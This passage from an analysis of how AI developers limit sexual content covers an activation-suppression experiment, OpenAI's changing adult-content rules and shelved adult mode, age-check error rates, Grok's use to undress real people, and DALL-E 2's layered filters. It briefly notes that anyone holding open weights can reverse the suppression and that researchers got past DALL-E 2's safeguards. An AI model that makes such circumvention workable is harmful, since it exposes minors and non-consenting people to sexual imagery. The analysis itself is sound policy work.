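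Another language model rated 50,000 pairs of texts, one written with the suppression and one without, for sexual content on a scale from 0 to 2. With suppression, the average fell from 0.668 to 0.154, while average quality stayed at about 1 out of 2. Of the texts written without suppression, 555 scored 2 for sexual content, and their counterparts averaged only 0.144. Some of that drop would have happened anyway, because a second attempt at the most explicit texts is likely to score lower even without suppression. Only about 1 percent of the unsuppressed texts got the top score, so most of the change in the overall average came from milder material.

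The method is more flexible than removal because a company could change α for each customer and request, with very little extra computation and no retraining. A positive value would make the model write more sexual content instead of less. But anyone with the weights could also change α, so the method offers no protection for an open-weight model.

Suppression may also fail to distinguish between contexts. A prototype that favours the names of body parts could contribute to both pornography and advice about sexual health. The experiment measured general writing quality, which wouldn't show whether the model had become worse at explaining contraception. It also didn't test the suppression against people trying to get around it.

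### When the policy changes

OpenAI's rules on adult material show how quickly a decision about training data can go out of date. An early version of its usage policies, probably from 2023, disallowed "adult content, adult industries, and dating apps". GZERO Media's *The sexy side of AI* reports that a later version, aimed at businesses building on OpenAI's models, ruled out "sexually explicit or suggestive content" except for scientific and educational purposes.

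In May 2024 OpenAI published the first Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, while its usage policies cover what people may do with them. *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) lists a rule against responding with NSFW content. According to Brown, who quotes the Model Spec, this included erotica, extreme gore and slurs. OpenAI was already considering an exception for adults.

The company relaxed the rule nine months later. The February 2025 version prohibited outright only sexual content involving minors, Wilkins reported in *OpenAI Says It Will Move to Allow Smut*. Fortune (2025) adds that the new guidelines permitted written erotica in appropriate contexts. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a blogger's summary, lists erotica and gore as "sensitive" content.

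In October 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. Later that month, OpenAI introduced usage policies that prohibited sexual violence and non-consensual intimate content, and the current policies use the same words. OpenAI postponed the adult mode twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026.

The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Financial Times, gives several reasons for the decision. Advisers feared that users would become unhealthily attached to the chatbot, and some investors thought the likely profit too small for the risk. Engineers also found it harder than expected to get models built to avoid sexual content to produce it reliably. When they used datasets with sexual content, the models also wrote about incest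 and bestiality, which the engineers had trouble filtering out.

This is the closest thing to public evidence about what happens when a developer tries to reverse a restriction on sexual content. The Next Web doesn't specify how OpenAI had built the models to avoid it. If the company had removed erotic text from the pretraining data, that removal may have caused the difficulty. If it had relied on refusal training, the episode suggests that later controls can also be hard to reverse. Both could have contributed.

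The second problem would apply whichever method OpenAI had used. A developer that restores sexual text has to separate what its new policy allows from what it still forbids. It could restore the permitted part more easily if it had sorted and labelled the material by type before pretraining. A filter that only scores pages as explicit or not explicit doesn't provide those labels.

OpenAI would also have needed to know which users were adults. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that its age-checking system mistook minors for adults in about 12 percent of cases. ChatGPT had 100 million underage users a week, so at that rate it would have misjudged about 12 million of them. Removing the data has an advantage here, because a model that can't write erotica won't write it for a teenager the system mistakes for an adult.

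ChatGPT's adult mode was still on hold in September 2026, A Crítica reported, so ChatGPT was stricter about erotica than OpenAI's published usage policies. The rules have become tighter for younger users. OpenAI's November policies prohibit sexual roleplay involving minors. *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026) reports that the company had launched a version of ChatGPT in August for people aged 13 to 17, with stronger limits on explicit content.

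Separate rules for teenagers still have to work in practice. Two months after ChatGPT for Teens launched, the advocacy group Common Sense Media found that the teen version's guardrails weren't working as promised (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*).

### When a hosted model has weak controls

Keeping a model on its own servers lets a company control it, but the company still has to do so. From December 2025, people used the image-editing feature of Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress real people in photographs. Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* notes that the victims included children. xAI could have checked every uploaded photograph, every request, and every finished picture before the user received it, but whatever checks it had were not enough.

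The case doesn't reveal what Grok's image model was trained on. An image generator can produce some nudity even when nothing in its training data was flagged, so the pictures don't prove that xAI left pornography in the data. They also don't show how much worse the pictures would have been if xAI had removed it.

Later controls are better suited than data removal to stopping people from using a model to undress someone in a photograph, because the harm depends on who is pictured and whether they agreed. The training data can't establish either fact. A filter can't confirm consent either, but it can block all requests to undress people in uploaded photographs. Some adults would then be unable to edit pictures of themselves this way, which seems a minor loss.

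OpenAI combined data filtering with later controls when it released DALL-E 2 in April 2022. Kamachee and colleagues report that it filtered the training data, blocked prompts containing explicit content or the names of celebrities, checked the finished images and suspended suspicious users. Researchers still got DALL-E 2 to produce some explicit images, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it to make NCII of particular people on a large scale.

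OpenAI used all these measures at once, so we can't tell from the DALL-E 2 case how much the data filter contributed. It probably mattered most when an unusual prompt got past the other checks, because the model had seen fewer explicit images. A similar filter might have limited the damage at xAI, at least until the company strengthened its other controls.
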